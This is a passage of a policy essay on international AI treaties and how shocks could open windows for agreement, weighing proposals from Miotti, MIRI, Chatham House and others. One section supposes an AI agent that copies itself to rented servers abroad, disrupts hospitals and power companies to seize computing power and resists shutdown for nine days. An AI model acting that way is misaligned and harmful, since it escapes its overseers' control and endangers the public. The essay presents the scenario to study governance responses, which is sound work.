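Suppose a small group uses a downloaded model to solve problems in growing and spreading a virus, and several thousand people die in a dozen countries, including the United States and China.

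Nobody could dismiss this harm, and both powers would feel it. The cause would be easier to dispute. Investigators would have to show that the attackers could not have managed without the model, using textbooks or a trained biologist instead. If a Chinese company had published the model, American politicians might blame China, and the argument could damage cooperation as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 did. The Biological Weapons Convention would provide a forum, but it has no inspectorate.

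The conditional treaty would fit this shock best, because it provides for tests of dangerous abilities. Governments could add Chatham House's "red lines" for AI-assisted weapons work. Miotti's proposed ban on possessing powerful models might also become popular again. After a shock, a clause that matches the public's anger can get attention even if officials can't enforce it.

A single international laboratory would seem less relevant, and a compute cap might not apply to the attackers' model if it was small or distilled. Governments might instead start with companies that make DNA to order, which the main AI drafts did not cover.

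### Loss of control at one company

In a third case, an agent at an American developer copies itself to rented servers in five countries. It disrupts hospitals and electricity companies while trying to obtain more computing power, and engineers need nine days to shut it down.

Many of the 2023 proposals were meant to address this kind of danger. During those nine days, governments would need contact points and someone with authority to order cloud companies to switch off servers. Miotti's hotline and national emergency plans would help. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. The framework is an outline, and lawyers would still have to decide who could invoke it.

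Once the agent was under control, supporters of the conditional treaty and supporters of MIRI's halt would each claim the event proved their case. Governments that blamed one careless developer would favour audits, while those that blamed the technology might consider a halt. The Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues designed to spread access to AI, would attract little interest in the meantime.

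The political conditions would be worse than in the financial case. The developer would hold most of the evidence, the US government might treat the failure as a domestic matter, and the Chinese government might see a chance to catch up. The July break-in, a milder shock of this kind, led to an incident channel and voluntary promises. Governments might agree to more after a more harmful event, but a catastrophic one could leave them no time to negotiate.

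The 2023 drafts are therefore least needed after the shock most likely to produce international agreement. Advocates can partly correct this mismatch by starting with provisions that would help in all three cases, such as incident reports, agreed investigators and legal power to shut down a system.

### Acting now or preparing for a crisis

Miotti thinks governments should not wait. In his June essay, he argued that they can still monitor an agreement because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. He warned that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible and might allow terrorists to build superintelligence. After the July break-in, he again urged governments not to wait.

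Miotti also thinks that political support is broader than it looks. In 2025 Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called for a prohibition. More than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada have warned about superintelligence and called for binding limits. Miotti accepts that Washington has little interest in international cooperation, but says people once had the same doubts about nuclear non-proliferation.

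That comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost six years after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The treaty also mainly restrained countries without the bomb, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain those leading its development.

Wilkinson and colleagues start from the premise that better summits cannot end the deadlock between the two powers. The United States, for example, can regulate its companies at home and has no incentive to bind them internationally. They would prefer agreement before a crisis and call preparing for one "explicitly second-best". They also want governments to set up communication channels and expert networks now.

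Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, thinks rivalry and money have ruled out a halt but not new institutions. Garekar reported that, in a discussion in New York, he said China had missed the industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again". A Chinese leader who sees AI this way would need a very strong reason to stop.

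Companies are less united than Balakrishnan's argument about money implies. In September Amodei called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea without giving details. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Some powerful people now support a slower pace, but that would still fall well short of a halt.

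Part of the dispute is about time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a one-in-five chance of a shock large enough to open a window, and that monitoring stays possible for five more years. The chance of at least one such shock is then 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If monitoring stays possible for only three years, the chance falls to about 49 per cent. Even if a shock comes, governments might fail to use the window, or the shock might be the disaster they wanted to prevent.

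The events of autumn 2026 support Chatham House's account of the deadlock, because a real incident led to new promises but did not make the American government accept international regulation. They do not refute Miotti's point that delay makes monitoring harder. Both strategies require a government sponsor, national laws and trained inspectors, so much of the practical work is the same.

The main conflict is over what the sponsor's text should contain. A government that would sponsor an incident convention may refuse to sponsor a ban, and campaigners who insist on the ban could lose its help. An institution like the one Singapore suggested could later become the place where states negotiate a halt, but it could also make rapid development look safe enough to continue. Balakrishnan himself said that rules give people the confidence to "move faster", which is the opposite of what Miotti wants.

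### The danger of rules made in haste

A window can also produce a bad agreement. Officials under pressure may write rules for the last accident, skip consultation and choose whatever looks decisive. International rules are hard to remove because every party has to consent to the change or leave the agreement. A compute limit set in a panic might cover the wrong models within two years, and new powers to monitor researchers could outlast the danger that justified them.

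The reforms after the 2008 financial crisis show how lasting such choices can be. Institutions dominated by rich countries wrote many of the rules, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little influence. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the resulting inequalities persist today, and that critics also say the emergency response entrenched the power of financial regulators. An AI agreement that the United States and China wrote in a few weeks could likewise exclude most of the world.

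They reply that crises tend to produce rules of some kind whether or not anyone has prepared. If so, officials without a draft will have to improvise. Drafting early also gives opponents time to find mistakes and poorer countries time to ask for changes.

This is a good argument for drafting in public and letting people contest the text, but a weaker one for keeping a finished text in reserve. An old draft may still have had little scrutiny, and governments in a hurry may adopt it simply because it is available. MIRI warned that its own first draft might contain foolish mistakes. Lawyers, developers and officials from countries without large AI companies should therefore search these texts for flaws and loopholes before a crisis.

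Governments could also make emergency measures temporary, as MIRI's later agreement does for urgent changes to its limits. An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken rule, but it also gives companies a reason to wait until the rule ends. Reporting duties could safely be permanent because they are a small burden and remain useful as AI changes. A halt or a research ban would do more damage if it were wrong, so governments should have to vote again to keep it.
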